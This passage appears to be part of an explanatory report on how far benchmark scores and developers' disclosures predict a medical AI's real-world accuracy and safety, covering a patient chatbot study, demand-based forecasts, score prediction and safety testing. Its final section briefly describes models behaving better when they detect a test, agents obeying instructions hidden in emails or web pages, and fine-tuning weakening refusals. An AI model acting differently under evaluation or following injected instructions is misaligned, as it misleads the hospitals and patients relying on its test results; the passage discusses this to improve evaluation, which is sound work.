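| Patients | Conversation | Model's | 64% | 19 |
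| Patients | Conversation | User's | 34% | 30 |

The first two falls, 31 points in total, come from task assumptions, so a benchmark made of real conversations could have revealed them. The last fall, of 30 points, appeared only when the users' own answers were scored. Assuming users named the right condition only when the model had found it, they missed it in nearly half of the cases where the model had found it (30 of 64).

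The even split between the two types may not hold elsewhere. It comes from one study, and the 30 points are what remains after the first two steps, so they include the effect of any other difference between the tests and the study. The falls of 12 and 19 points could also change if the steps came in another order. Within the same study, accuracy fell by 12 points on the course of action and by 61 on the condition. A hospital therefore can't subtract a standard amount from a benchmark score, just as it can't from an AUROC in one of Epic's briefs.

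Two other studies that Raman and colleagues discuss support the same conclusion. In one, models that did well on medical licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records. In the other, health workers changed their diagnoses and test orders after a model's advice, and the notes they wrote with its help got better ratings. But they became no better at giving tests, such as malaria tests, to the patients who needed them. A hospital that asked only whether staff liked the tool would have predicted a benefit that did not occur.

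The proposed remedy is another document, the BenchmarkCard. In it, the benchmark's designers state who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, whether it takes one message or several, whether the model's answer is final, and what outcome they measured. The deployer then marks which of these match its own setting. For a patient chatbot and the benchmark with the 95% score, four of the five don't match and the fifth matches only partly. With the card, the hospital would have had reason not to expect 95%, but it couldn't have predicted 34%. Nobody has yet tested whether such cards improve deployers' decisions.

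The same team recommends that deployers first test the task assumptions on a small sample of conversations and run a study with users only if the results are good enough. This order saves money, because a model that already fails on patients' messages doesn't need a trial. The team also suggests a public database of trials, which would let a hospital learn from other hospitals' users, though the hospital would still have to judge whether its own patients resemble those users.

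Their argument is weaker where software can check the result automatically, and they accept that coding tests can closely resemble real use. Newer models may also be better at asking patients for missing details, which would narrow the gap in the middle of the table. A hospital can't tell whether they are better from a one-message benchmark on which older models already scored 95%.

### Forecasts from the demands of a task

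Some forecasts of a model's own answers have been much more accurate. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes each question by what it demands instead of by its subject. It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as length. The language model GPT-4o followed written rules to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

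The team then tested 15 language models on these questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model with an ability of 4 should succeed on about half of the questions at level 4. These estimates help to explain why a model can score very differently on benchmarks with similar labels. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were a little above 4. A typical question in the easiest benchmark required levels of 0 to 2, while questions in the hardest often required 4 or 5.

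The ratings also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. GPT-4o scored 88% on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, but the questions varied mainly in how much searching through text they required. A hospital that wants a model to calculate drug doses could easily treat that score as stronger evidence than it is.

To make forecasts, the team trained a separate statistical model for each language model. It takes a question's ratings and predicts the chance of a correct answer. The AUROC here shows how well these predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, and the calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates:

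| Questions to forecast | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 points |

A forecast based on a model's average score gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5. On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from a question's text did about as well as the ratings. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and was even lower on new benchmarks.

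A hospital could use this method without knowing any right answers. Suppose it rates 500 old messages in this way, and the method forecasts a 90% chance of success for 300 of them and 50% for the other 200. The expected accuracy is (270 + 100) / 500, or 74%. The hospital could also send messages with a 50% forecast to a nurse and let the model answer the rest. To make these forecasts, it needs the language model's results on the rated questions, which the developer or an outside evaluator could publish.

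The method assumes that questions with the same ratings are equally hard for the model wherever they come from, which is a narrower assumption than no outcome-relationship shift. The results on new benchmarks suggest that this is roughly true of exam-like questions, but they don't show that it is true of patients' messages, and no people used the models in these tests. Zhou and colleagues also had very few good questions above level 5, so the scales may be of little use for the newest models, which can do much harder tasks. An error of 4 points is small compared with the 30-point drop from the model's answers to the users' answers in the medical study.

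### Forecasts from earlier models

When a provider replaces a model, a deployer may have many results for the old model and few for the new. Researchers have developed forecasts for a similar situation to save money on benchmarks. They run a new model on a few questions and use older models' results to predict its score on the whole set.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. Every method could use only 50 questions for each new model. In one test, the older and newer models were a random split of the same group. In the other, the older models were the weakest half and the new ones were the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a provider releases an upgrade. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

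| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best method for similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Sample average corrected with older models' results | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that did best on similar models had nearly three times the error of a plain average on stronger ones. It had learned how scores on the 50 questions related to total scores among weak models, and that relationship was different among strong ones. Only the method in the last row still beat the plain average on stronger models.

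That method uses older models' results to check whether the 50 questions happened to be easy. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions and a new model gets 80% of the 50 right. From the older models' answers, the method predicts that a model like this one would get 75% on the 50 questions and 70% on the other 950, so the sample was about five points too easy. Because the other questions make up 95% of the benchmark, the correction is 0.95 × (70 − 75) = −4.75 points, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 75.25%. If the older results are uninformative, the correction helps little, but the estimate still relies mostly on the new model's own answers.

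With stronger models, testing 100 random questions instead of 50 cut the error to 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. A deployer with its own set of questions should therefore run all of them on the new version if it can. Staff can mark the answers straight away, so this doesn't require months of waiting for outcomes as a sepsis test does. If the true accuracy is 80%, the margin of error is 11 points with a sample of 50 messages and 4 points with 400. A study of what patients do with the answers would still take longer.

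### Safety results

A model can answer questions well and still be unsafe, for example by giving instructions for self-harm or sending one patient's details to another. Developers often report tests for such behaviour in a system card, a document that covers a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. These disclosures are less detailed than those on capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies they studied tested risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Three reported how well their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for others to repeat the safeguard tests.

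Serious failures are usually rare, so even a perfect test record leaves some uncertainty. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent tests, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a hospital whose patients send 100,000 messages a year would see about 300 unsafe responses. Some users also look for weaknesses. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

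Fine-tuning makes the documented results less relevant because it changes the model that the developer tested. The weights that determine how a model writes a discharge letter also affect whether it refuses a dangerous request. Training on harmless examples can therefore weaken refusals, particularly if the assistant always complies in those examples. The developer can't report this effect in advance because it has never seen the hospital's examples. The hospital should run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, but it may have to write them itself, since IBM was the only company in the Index to release a risk test that outsiders could repeat.

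Results in one language may not carry over to another because the overlap condition fails. If a model learned what to refuse mainly from English examples, it may not refuse the same request in Somali. It may also miss an emergency that a patient describes with an unfamiliar idiom. Knowing the mix of languages in the training data would give the hospital some warning, but eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the properties of those data. An overall safety score can hide the problem, so the hospital needs results for each language its patients use.

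An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a records system, and longer tasks give it more opportunities to fail. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful action, a task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one. The steps aren't actually independent, because an early mistake stays in the record that the model works from and can lead to others. The agent may also read an email or web page in which somebody has hidden instructions for it. A test of single questions covers none of these situations, and even a test of long tasks can include only a tiny share of the possible sequences of steps.

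A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it refuses harmful requests more often in an obvious test than in ordinary use, the documented failure rate will be too low, and adding more tests of the same kind won't correct it. The model can only react to clues in its input, such as an invented company name or an overly neat scenario, so the test inputs must differ from real ones in a way that affects the outcome, even if the test's writers consider them equivalent.

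The hospital can reduce this problem by running real past messages, with names removed, through the finished system, because these contain fewer signs of a test. If the system is an agent, the hospital also needs a realistic copy of its email and records software, so the agent can act without reaching patients.
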